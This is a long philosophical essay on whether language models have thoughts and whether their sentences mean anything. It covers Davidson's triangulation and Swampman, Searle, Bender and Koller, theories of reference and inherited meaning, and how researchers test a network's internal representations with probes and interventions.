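Davidson's answer to that question is triangulation. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) points out that Davidson uses it to explain both how anyone acquires the idea of error and what determines the object of a thought.

Davidson explains error by analogy with surveying. A surveyor can find the distance to a tower by sighting it from both ends of a line of known length. A man bolted to the ground could see the tower's direction but couldn't work out its distance, and Davidson thinks the question of distance would not even make sense to him. In the same way, he argues, someone with only one point of view could not understand the idea that the world differs from how it seems. Another person supplies a second point of view on the same world, and language is the line that connects the two.

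His account of how thoughts get their objects works like this, if we take a child who is learning the word "table":

1. The child makes roughly the same sound whenever there is a table in front of her.
2. The table is one cause of the sound, but so are the light reaching her eyes, the pattern on her retinas and the factory where the table came from. If we consider the child alone, nothing singles out one of these as the thing she is responding to.
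3. Her father also responds to the table, and he finds her sounds similar to one another.
4. If we trace the causes of both people's responses outwards, the lines meet at the table. They don't meet at anyone's retinas, because each person has their own.
5. Each of them notices the other's responses and connects them with the table.
6. They begin to communicate. When she calls a bench a table he corrects her, and she comes to understand that what she says and thinks about an object can be wrong.

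Two animals could reach the fifth step. Davidson considers such interaction necessary for thought but not sufficient, because he thinks only communication can supply the idea of objective truth.

A model confined to text does not get past the second step with tables or bridges. When a user asks about the bridge, the barrier may have caused the user's belief, but the model responds only to the user's words, so the text is the only thing they both respond to.

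Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is meant to show why history matters as well as present connections. He introduced the name in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) and returned to the case in "Representation and Interpretation". Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers their questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denies that it has any thoughts, because it has never met these friends, or any dogs or houses, so nothing in its head is about them. He says its strange origin is not the reason. By the same reasoning, Swampman could acquire thoughts if he lived and learned among people, and so could a machine.

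### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two other well-known arguments also conclude that skill with words is not enough, and people often confuse them with Davidson's. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines that he sits in a locked room and receives questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses an English rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send back, going only by the shapes of the symbols. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

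Searle and Davidson agree that syntax alone doesn't provide a semantics, but they disagree about what is missing. Some critics told Searle to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. He replied that the camera would only send more symbols to the man in the room, who still wouldn't know what they meant. Davidson would think the robot much better placed to mean something by its symbols, provided that it had learned from the things around it. Searle asks what the man in the room understands, whereas Davidson asks what an interpreter could find out by observing the machine and its surroundings. They also disagree about Swampman. Searle thinks that the brain's causal powers produce understanding, so on his view Swampman, whose brain has all the powers that Davidson's had, understands English from the start.

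The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate. In their octopus argument, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, until the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can make with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to offer, since it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

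Bender and Koller's argument is about what a learner can get from a certain kind of data. The octopus has thoughts and may know all about crabs and currents. It lacks only a way to connect English words with things. Davidson asks the more basic question of what it takes to have any thoughts at all. Bender and Koller also allow that a system might learn meaning if its data included something besides form, such as pictures, and they don't require it to have lived among speakers. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) comes closer to Davidson. It uses Bender and Koller's thesis to deny that language models are linguistic, and adds that language is primarily social and that people project meaning onto the models' output.

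The prediction that the learner would fail to give useful advice about the bear is now the weakest part of the story, because language models trained on huge amounts of text give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The argument now depends on the claim that a learner could master every pattern in the messages without knowing which things the words refer to.

### Lacking some concepts and lacking thought

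Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accuses Davidson of confusing the lack of certain concepts with the lack of any ability to think. Kuczynski accepts that a thought about a particular thing often requires causal contact with it. Suppose John has met Bob, and elsewhere an exact duplicate of John has met an exact duplicate of Bob. John and his duplicate each think about the man they have met, although their brains are alike. Kuczynski then imagines that a sandstorm happens to assemble Robo-John, who behaves just like John. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he fails to refer to Plato, but it doesn't follow that he has no thoughts.

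Kuczynski points out that someone who dreams about unicorns is thinking, even though there are no unicorns for her to have met. He believes that a brain kept alive in a vat could be as good at mathematics as its duplicate in a body. It could also have the concept of a leg, because having that concept only requires knowing what legs do. It could then think that one four-legged creature was chasing another, without having any particular creature in mind. If a follower of Davidson insisted that even this thought requires contact with the world, Kuczynski would rather stop defining intelligence as the ability to handle propositions, because he thinks it obvious that a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would not be stupid.

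Davidson says that a computer which has never encountered a dog can't mean dog by "dog", and he immediately adds that there is no reason to think it means anything at all. The second claim needs its own argument, because a machine that knew nothing of dogs might still have thoughts about numbers, or about the text in front of it.

But Kuczynski's examples support thought in brains more than in computers. We readily grant thoughts to a brain in a vat because it is like ours and we suppose that it has experiences, and we can't suppose this of a language model. His point about legs also assumes that the brain can think about standing and walking, and Davidson would ask what makes its thoughts be about those things. Kuczynski's objection counters an argument against thinking machines without showing that any machine thinks, and he leaves open whether Turing's does.

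### The objection from Swampman

Many philosophers treat Swampman as a problem for Davidson's view rather than an argument for it. Swampman goes home, cooks dinner and comforts a friend. We could explain his behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to him, as successfully as we explained Davidson's. It is hard to accept that every such explanation is false because Swampman came into existence by coincidence.

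The case is also hard to reconcile with radical interpretation. The interpreter works from what a speaker does and would do, and Swampman and Davidson are the same in those respects. Ludwig says more generally that having a concept is a matter of what someone can do with it, however he acquired it. An interpreter who knew all of a creature's dispositions and its surroundings could interpret it without knowing about its past.

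Davidson's best examples of states that need a history are memory and acquaintance. Nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it, however much she has heard about it, because remembering an event partly consists in being affected by it. Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding for the same reason, but it doesn't follow that he can't believe the bridge is closed while he stands in front of the barrier and looks for another way across. So a thinker's history plausibly determines which friend he is thinking of, or whether his word applies to dogs or cogs, but Davidson has not shown that a creature without a history can't think at all.

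The objection supports the case for content in language models less than one might expect, because these models don't arise by coincidence. Developers train them, and that training is a history of some kind.

### Whether it takes two to think

Ludwig doubts that anyone needs a second person to make sense of error. A woman thinks she sees a man standing on a distant hillside. Two minutes later, she has walked closer and finds a small withered tree there. She knows that men don't turn into trees, so she can't keep both beliefs, and she concludes that the first was wrong. She has had two points of view on the same hillside without anyone else's help.

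Ludwig also denies that a second person settles what a thought is about. Suppose two people watching the news on an old television exclaim at the same moment. Their exclamations have several common causes, including the picture on the screen, the electron beam behind the screen, the signal in the cable, the broadcast from the studio and the event in the news. Adding a viewer therefore rules out causes inside each person's body but leaves many outside. In practice we say that the viewers are responding to the event, just as we say that the child is responding to the table, because we find these things salient and assume that other people do too. But this is a fact about human psychology, and a creature that could sense magnetic fields might group things quite differently. Ludwig argues that Davidson can't rely on what we find salient, because he wanted to derive facts about thought from facts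 about behaviour and surroundings.

*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (2020) addresses the dispute by discussing a book on triangulation by Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) defends Davidson by distinguishing two problems. The *distance problem* is how far along the causal chain the object lies, for instance at the table or the retina. The *aspect problem* is which feature of the object matters, such as its shape, colour or being furniture. She thinks that two creatures that merely react together can solve the distance problem, but that solving the aspect problem requires the speakers themselves to settle what counts as similar to what, and to distinguish what is similar from what only seems so.

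Verheggen argues that two speakers can do this because they can disagree about whether the bench is a table and settle the matter without relying on either one's word alone. Someone who had been alone all her life would always be the only judge, so whatever seemed right to her would be right. Verheggen also rejects the way Ludwig sets up the question, which is to compare the behaviour of a solitary Robin with that of Robin and Friday and ask what Friday adds. She replies that nobody can explain meaning from outside in this way, and that we have to consider how speakers deal with each other from within their exchanges.

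Ludwig's argument about error is more convincing. The woman on the hillside doesn't alone decide whether she is right, because however long she insists that there is a man there, he will never answer her. Agreement doesn't make a judgement correct either, since two people can agree and both be wrong. Verheggen is right that nothing about the tree by itself determines whether the woman's word applies to withered trees, trees or plants. But speakers who settle such a question together must already find many of the same things alike, or they wouldn't know what they were disagreeing about. Triangulation is a plausible account of how people come to share words. It doesn't prove that thought requires other speakers, so a machine's lack of them would not prove that it has no thoughts. To have thoughts, a machine would still need contact with things that could go against its expectations.

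### Whether current models have such a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023. In a later post, they note that images, tools and post-training have become more important since then. The arguments above were mostly written with simpler machines in mind.

Even a model trained only on text has some causal connection with dogs, since people who had met dogs wrote much of the text. *Understanding AI* (2024) calls this indirect causal grounding, and says that models extract some of the structure of the world from what people have written. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that models have no unmediated access to the world, and so they avoid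 the problem of how symbols come to be about things without solving it.

Requiring direct contact with everything a person thinks about would be too strict, since most people know about squid from books and films. Davidson only requires that a thought about squid *somehow* trace back to squid. But he also says that nobody understands a language without many connections between her words and her own experience. People who have never encountered a squid have still encountered fish, water and food, while a model trained only on text has encountered none of these. On Davidson's view, its indirect connection with dogs is therefore probably not enough.

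The case for the model is stronger when it can take in images. Suppose a model describes a photograph of the bridge as showing an open road, and a person looking at the same photograph points out the barrier. They are responding to a common object and to each other, much like the child and her father. Ludwig's television problem arises here too, because the image file is a common cause of their responses, as is the barrier. We say that the person is thinking about the barrier partly because she has come across barriers outside photographs.

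Tools bring the model closer still. A model that writes a program can run it, find that a test fails, and change the code. The programmer working with it can see the same failure, and neither can make the test pass just by saying so. This situation has most of what Davidson asked for in the first five steps. But the object they share is a piece of software, and showing that the same model has thoughts about bridges would take a further argument.

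Correction during post-training is less like a father's correction than it sounds. The model does not observe the people who rank its answers or what they were looking at. These people may also prefer an answer because it reads well, without checking it against anything. Training on checked results is better in this respect, since a program's failure doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, treats chatbots trained on feedback separately from plain language models, so that one can attribute semantics to the chatbots alone. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, notes that such systems develop partly through real exchanges with people. He sees a very loose parallel with Davidson's demand that a theory of meaning be built from actual communication.

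It is also unclear what the history belongs to. Training changes the model's weights, and every later conversation starts from them but usually leaves them unchanged. If a user points out that the model has mistaken a jetty for a bridge, the correction affects its answers only while it remains in the text the model is processing. The next user may get the same mistake. Some systems save notes for later conversations, and developers can use old conversations as training data, but otherwise the correction is lost.

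If the thinker is the model, meaning the trained weights, it has a long history of adjustment. But it never takes part in an exchange as a single participant, because many copies run at once and none is affected by what the others are told. If the thinker is what runs during one conversation, it does take part in a real exchange, but a short one, and nearly everything it brings comes from before the exchange began.

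A conversation with a model resembles Swampman in that it starts with knowledge it did not itself acquire. But Swampman matches Davidson only by luck, whereas a running copy of a model is as it is because of the training. If a thought must trace back causally to its object, the copy inherits whatever connections the training created. Davidson also imagines a builder who copies a person molecule by molecule, and he seems to assume that the copy thinks and feels. He doesn't explain why this copy would have thoughts when Swampman does not, but the obvious difference is that the builder had a real person to copy.

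Current chatbots mostly lack the continuing part of the history, in which the same creature that made a mistake about the jetty learns from it and goes on to deal with other jetties. This is a greater difficulty than inheritance. Akoğlan concludes that sophisticated language models challenge Davidson's objections but do not overcome them. Astapova-Viazmina (2026), writing in the Ukrainian journal *Philosophical Thought*, warns that without a history and a causal connection with a shared world, AI may remain a "semantic zombie". She suggests a parallel between Davidson's triangulation and Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Davidson's argument gives no reason to deny thoughts to a machine like Klara, who watches people from a shop window, goes to live with a family, and remembers what she has learned about them.

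## The dispute over whether a model's sentences mean anything

Davidson allowed that a reader could be right to find meaning in a machine's answers even if the machine meant nothing by them, so whether the sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether the machine does. When a model answers a question about a real bridge with "The bridge is closed", the sentence may be true or false, as it would be on a road sign, or it may only resemble such a sentence, as a cloud can resemble a face.

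### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that there is only a resemblance. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have attitudes of the right kind.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. The argument doesn't depend on the octopus's lack of contact with bears and sticks, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can talk about things they have never encountered.

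Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an ambiguous sentence to defend the claim that meaning requires intentions. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, so the sentence has two possible truth conditions. Suppose Sita has glimpsed something in the window and takes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false. If so, her intention to talk about the animal settled what she said, and the words alone, the object in the window and her listeners' understanding did not.

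Suppose a language model outputs the same sentence. If the model doesn't intend to talk about either kind of bat, then on this argument nothing makes the sentence about one kind rather than the other, so the sentence has no truth condition.

Pronouns and comparisons raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be Maya, or Sita, who may need glasses to see that far. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she means people in general.

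The examples so far support only the claim that speakers' intentions determine which of the meanings English already provides they are using. To argue that all of a model's output is meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages and mean something different in each. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. A speaker therefore has to adopt one set of conventions, and they think this requires beliefs about what her words mean and how her audience will understand them.

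That seems too much to ask of a child, who can talk without knowing what a convention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a belief that contains her concept of the animal leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal, even if she couldn't explain this.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that taking part in language doesn't require communicative intentions. His examples include a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie, and a priest whose words marry a couple because of his office. These examples work well against Grice's requirement that a speaker intend her audience to recognise her intention. They work less well against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, because the two-year-old presumably has a thought about the cookie that leads her to speak.

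### Whether models lack such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack implicit intentions because of how the systems work. Tokens are often fragments of words, so they don't mark which units carry meaning. The letters "bat" receive the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket. Engineers use the same type of network for protein structures and brain scans, and nothing in its design identifies the input as language. Since training rewards models for predicting tokens, they argue, any implicit intention would be an intention to predict tokens.

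They contrast the model with a woman named Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers which train connects them, and answers because she wants to help. The model picks each token partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

Several of these reasons are weak. The code for "bat" is the same only where it enters the network. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then adjusts a token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" in a passage about caves soon differs from the one in a passage about cricket. The general-purpose design is also weak evidence, because training determines whether such a network becomes a language model or a protein model. Developers can also set the randomness to zero, and it would be strange if changing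 that setting gave the output a meaning. The point about predicting tokens is another case of the redescription fallacy.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that two different vectors need not be about two different things. But then their premise depends on whether a network's internal states are about the world, and describing how the network works doesn't settle that. Most of their opponents leave this premise uncontested and deny instead that a sentence needs an intention behind it each time it appears.

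### Why the outputs would still be useful

People learn a lot from a model's outputs, which is puzzling if the outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of Sita's sentence. The ant has asserted nothing, but someone who came across the trail would read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what such a reader finds *ersatz meaning*.

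On a sceptical view, a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, but users can still learn from them. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "A bat is a mammal and can fly." She takes "bat" to stand for the animal, since otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. According to the sceptic, she then gains a true belief by pretending that someone told her so. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, compares this view to Daniel Webster's reading of the Old Man in the Mountain, a rock formation, as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity.

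The account has a drawback. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a user who took the chatbot to be claiming that a cricket bat is a flying mammal would not strictly have misunderstood it, because it had no intended meaning. They also need to explain why the pretence works so well. Nobody could learn zoology from ants, but people can learn it from a model, and the obvious reason is that many of those who wrote its training text knew some zoology.

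### Words that come with a history

In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of use. Someone names a baby, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A person at the far end of the chain can refer to the bearer while knowing almost nothing about him.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false. She has still said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because she got the name from people who used it for Peano.

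Mandelkern and Linzen think a model is in much the same position as Lucy. Sceptics say that a model receives only linguistic forms, and that nobody can work out from forms alone what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories, because people had already used them to talk about things. If the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, they argue, the model's word refers to him too.

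Kripke, however, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears of Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is not using it for the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the required intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not state it, and that it amounts to a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, not a separate intention for each word. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this general intention, but see no clear argument that models can't.

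Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak as others do would not settle which kind of bat Sita meant. They make a similar point against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who propose that a system's term can refer to the main causal source of the information associated with that term in the system's training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source for that name in the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would, on this proposal, be talking about the boxer.

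This is a good objection if the relevant history ends with training. But the customer typed his name into the chatbot a moment earlier, and the name in the reply comes from his message. Likewise, a user who writes that her aardvark Napoleon is off his food has started a new chain, and any advice about Napoleon in the model's reply is about the aardvark.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* also starts from Kripke. As Millière and Buckner describe his argument, the intention to follow earlier use serves to keep a name attached to the same thing as it passes from one speaker to the next. Developers build language models to reproduce patterns in how people have used words, and this design serves the same purpose. Koch therefore grants that models may have no mental states but denies that reference needs them. He applies this to names and to kind terms such as "water" and "tiger".

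In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls the Kripkean approach needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by speaking. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach against him. Wheeler denies that a model's names continue human chains of communication, but he too thinks that the model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

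Jessica Pepp drops the intention requirement. People sometimes refer to someone involuntarily, and children use names competently. According to Millière and Buckner, she infers from such cases that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. If she is right, it doesn't matter whether a model's design can stand in for an intention.

Emma Borg holds that models' outputs have the standing content of the words and sentences they contain, because the models defer to the linguistic community. She agrees with the sceptics that models lack original intentionality. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on her earlier argument about the role of intentions. The first people to call part of a car the boot presumably intended something by it, but that doesn't mean everyone who now follows the convention needs a similar intention.

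Borg's distinction answers the argument that without intentions a string could belong to any possible language. It doesn't by itself settle which kind of bat is in the window, since the sentence's standing meaning allows both readings, but a sentence with two readings in English is still meaningful.

Some philosophers reject the emphasis on reference. Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who hold that a word's meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind, not on links to the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that a model could learn some meanings of this kind, because text contains rich evidence of how concepts relate. For instance, a model might mean *and* by "and" if it moves from two sentences to a single sentence joining them with "and", and back again. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern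 with high and low voltages, and that the pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if the items it joins are already true or false.

### Borrowing from a practice

Grindrod thinks that many writers ask about the wrong kind of meaning. They look for what gives mental states their content and then check whether models have it. He doubts that predicting words gives a network's internal states any task that involves the world, and he considers post-training too marginal to change that. His view of post-training is out of date, since much of a model's ability now comes from it, but his main proposal doesn't depend on that view. He holds that using a word means drawing on a system that already exists, so he turns to theories of what this requires of a speaker.

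Gareth Evans, whose recombination requirement applied to thoughts, also had a theory of names. He objected to Kripke's account with the case of Madagascar. People had used the name for part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo applied it to the island. He meant to follow local usage, but the name now refers to the island. Evans later proposed that each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with it, some of which may be wrong. *Producers* deal with the named object directly and can add to the information. *Consumers* rely on what producers have supplied when they use the name. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still use it to refer to Aristotle.

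For Grindrod, models are consumers. They can give a great deal of information about what a name stands for and rephrase it on request. Models with no special training for the task have also shown promising results in classifying names, for example as people, places or organisations. Grindrod had text-trained systems in mind when he called models nothing more than consumers. A model that reads a live picture of the barrier may be the first to record that the bridge is closed, which is closer to what a producer does.

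Evans still required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which one the speaker means when several things share a name. Grindrod explores a version without this requirement. He cites Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can help determine what an earlier word referred to. On this view, if the next few sentences are about wings and caves, "bat" referred to the animal.

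Ruth Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. She holds that a form of words has a lineage, as an organ does. Speakers keep reproducing it because its effect suits both them and their hearers. Statements stay in use because they tend to produce true beliefs by corresponding to how the world is. A particular sentence belongs to the lineage if this history helps to explain why it appeared, whatever is in the speaker's mind. The ant's trail doesn't belong, because the past use of English had nothing to do with it. Grindrod argues that a model's sentence does belong, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons why people used those words where they did.

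Grindrod excludes a *bigram model*, which picks each word by looking only at the word before. But a bigram model also outputs words because people once used them, so the difference is in how much of the words' past use explains the output, and it is hard to say how much is enough. He admits that words such as "that" remain a problem. Philosophers who don't appeal to intentions usually explain such words in terms of pointing, tone of voice or what is in plain view, and a model often has access to none of these. He suggests that communicative intentions may be one route to meaning, and that models take another.

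### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without having thoughts themselves. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison into a view they call *bibliotechnism*. They distinguish *basic* meaning, which words have when an agent with beliefs and intentions produces them, from *derivative* meaning, which words have because they come from words with basic meaning. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" has derivative meaning, and it would still be about Shakespeare if the page had blown into a faulty copier and been copied by accident.

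Unlike a photocopier, models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how a new sentence can inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word refers, as it would in a photocopy, but any sentence the words form is an accident, like one the wind has blown into sand. Another program takes existing sentences and swaps the names. It could produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still has a meaning, because the words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the form of the original sentence.

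A language model's sentences need more than grammar to be meaningful, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose *intelligibility* as the further requirement, which a sentence meets if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. They argue that a model's outputs are intelligible because its training text was, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If so, its new sentences inherit both the meanings of their words and the way those words fit together.

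Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but only because a copier does not change the text. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same strings as one trained on English. They conclude that the model responds to statistics and not to intelligibility.

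But a photocopier would also print the same marks from a page of English*, and the copy would mean whatever the page meant in that language. If a copy can inherit meaning this way, we should expect the model's sentences to do so too. The important difference is that a model rearranges its material, but the program that swaps names is a good reason to think meaning can survive some rearrangement.

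The idea of inheritance also helps with ambiguity. When a model outputs "bat" in an answer about caves, it does so partly because of training passages about the animal, and without them the answer would probably have been different. The word's origin can therefore favour one reading even without an intention. If a model produced Sita's sentence with no surrounding text, there might be no fact about which kind of bat it meant. But that problem would affect only a few isolated sentences.

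### A new name for something

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose a real historical figure and write about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, grew paranoid, worked with the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody in the training text had used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Nobody could have named those parts before, because the picture did not exist until the model drew it.

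If such names refer only derivatively, their reference must come from some person's attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where people could supply it:

- *Post-training.* People who rate a model's answers might connect its words with things. But models without this training would probably do the tasks well enough to have an equal claim.
- *The developers.* The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
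- *The user.* Whoever wrote the prompt may intend the new name to refer. But a program that generates random text could produce the same prompt by chance.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising suggestion, but it threatens to let in too much. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frogs, but they would not be using the English word.

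On the standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the examples as some evidence that models have intentions, on the view that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour. They thus reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise about models, but not their premise about meaning. Pepp suggests that a model might have a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, short of a full intention. Lederman and Mahowald are also somewhat sympathetic to a more modest answer, that most of a model's text has inherited meaning but the names it coins don't refer.

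The Robespierre example is weaker than it looks because the description may also fit Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with him and were guillotined alongside him. If a person had written the description, we could ask whom she had in mind, but GPT-4 may not have settled on anyone before it produced the text.

The picture is harder to dismiss, because its parts are on the screen. One could argue that the new names refer by way of old words. If the output includes "Oma is the tower on the left", then "tower" and "left" have inherited meanings and pick out part of the picture, and "Oma" stands for that part. But Borg's distinction doesn't help here, because it is about how people may follow a convention without the intentions that set it up, and coining a name sets up a new convention, if a very small one. Inheritance can therefore explain the meaning of ordinary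 sentences in a model's output much better than it can explain new names.

### Meaning without thought

Davidson's third property ties the content of thoughts to the meaning of sentences, which is why Kurt's interpreter learned what Kurt believed along with what his sentences meant. If a model's sentences inherit their meaning, this link does not hold for the model. An interpreter could write a correct theory of truth for everything the model outputs, including a T-sentence for "The bridge is closed", and still not know whether the model believes anything about the bridge.

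Davidson could accept this, because the model's words come from people, and in people meaning and belief may well depend on each other as he says. Meaning occurs without belief only in a system that borrows people's words. Grindrod similarly concludes that models' outputs would not be meaningless just because the models failed to meet the conditions for mental content.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the premise that meaning requires intentions, add that models have none, and infer that models' outputs mean nothing. Someone who finds it obvious that the outputs do mean something can infer from the same premise that models have intentions. Sceptics about machine minds who want to say that a model has given a false answer, and that there is no mind behind it, therefore need to reject the premise. They can then treat the sentence about the bridge as they treat the road sign. But then the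 sentence alone is no evidence that the model has a belief, and anyone who thinks it has one must look for evidence in its internal states or the rest of its behaviour.

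## The view that a model's internal states represent the world

If a model's sentences can have borrowed meaning with no belief behind them, we might look for a belief inside the network instead. When a user writes that the barrier at a bridge is down, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, which determine what it outputs next. Representationalists hold that some of this internal activity is about the world, just as a state of the commuter's brain is about her bridge. If they are right, the activity has content whether or not anyone reads the output.

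Engineers often use the word "representation" for any internal activity that correlates with something in the input. Philosophers usually ask for more.

### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner explain that most theories of representation share two conditions. A state meets the *information condition* if it reliably carries information about what it represents. Smoke carries information about fire, for example, because fires cause smoke. A state meets the *use condition* if the system relies on that information, so that changing the state would change the system's behavior in a way that fits what the state represents.

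Carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation, because too many things carry information. A puddle carries information about recent rain, but the pavement does nothing with it. The cells that first process vision in the brain are a better example of representation. They fire when an edge is in view, and later stages of vision use their activity to work out the shapes of things.

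A state could meet both conditions and still be incapable of error. Suppose flies, and sometimes bees, cause a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies or bees, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. Beliefs can be false, so a theory of representation needs a standard by which a state can be wrong.

Most theories take this standard from *function*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept past animals alive and so explains why there are hearts today. In the same way, the frog's state has the function of responding to flies if catching flies explains why frogs have it. When a bee sets the state off, the frog misrepresents the bee as a fly. Learning can also confer functions, because it too keeps internal states that work well and removes those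 that don't.

Engineers can give a device a function simply by intending it to have one, as they did with the camera that sent an alert about a lorry. But content that depends on their intentions looks derived, so a representationalist who wants to attribute original content to a language model needs the function to come from the training itself.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe Jerry Fodor's attempt to explain error without appealing to function. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra". Fodor proposed that painted mules cause this thought only because zebras do, whereas zebras would cause it even if painted mules did not. On this account, the thought is therefore about zebras, and it is a mistake when a mule causes it. Most arguments about language models rely on function instead, because training is an obvious source of it.

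### How to test for a representation

Researchers can check the information and use conditions by experiment. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model puts more probability on "are" than on "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Perhaps some pattern of activity in the network represents the subject as plural. A researcher could test this in four steps:

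1. She runs the model on many sentences whose subjects she knows to be singular or plural, and records the activity at one layer.
2. She trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell singular from plural using only the recorded activity. She then tries it on sentences that she did not use to train it. If it is nearly always right, the activity carries information about number.
3. She makes an *intervention*, altering the activity to remove the information about number while leaving other information in place. If the model now gets the verb wrong where it used to get it right, it was using that information.
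4. She looks at the model's own mistakes. If it outputs a plural verb after a singular subject, she checks whether the probe reads "plural". If so, she shifts the activity towards "singular" and sees whether the verb changes too.

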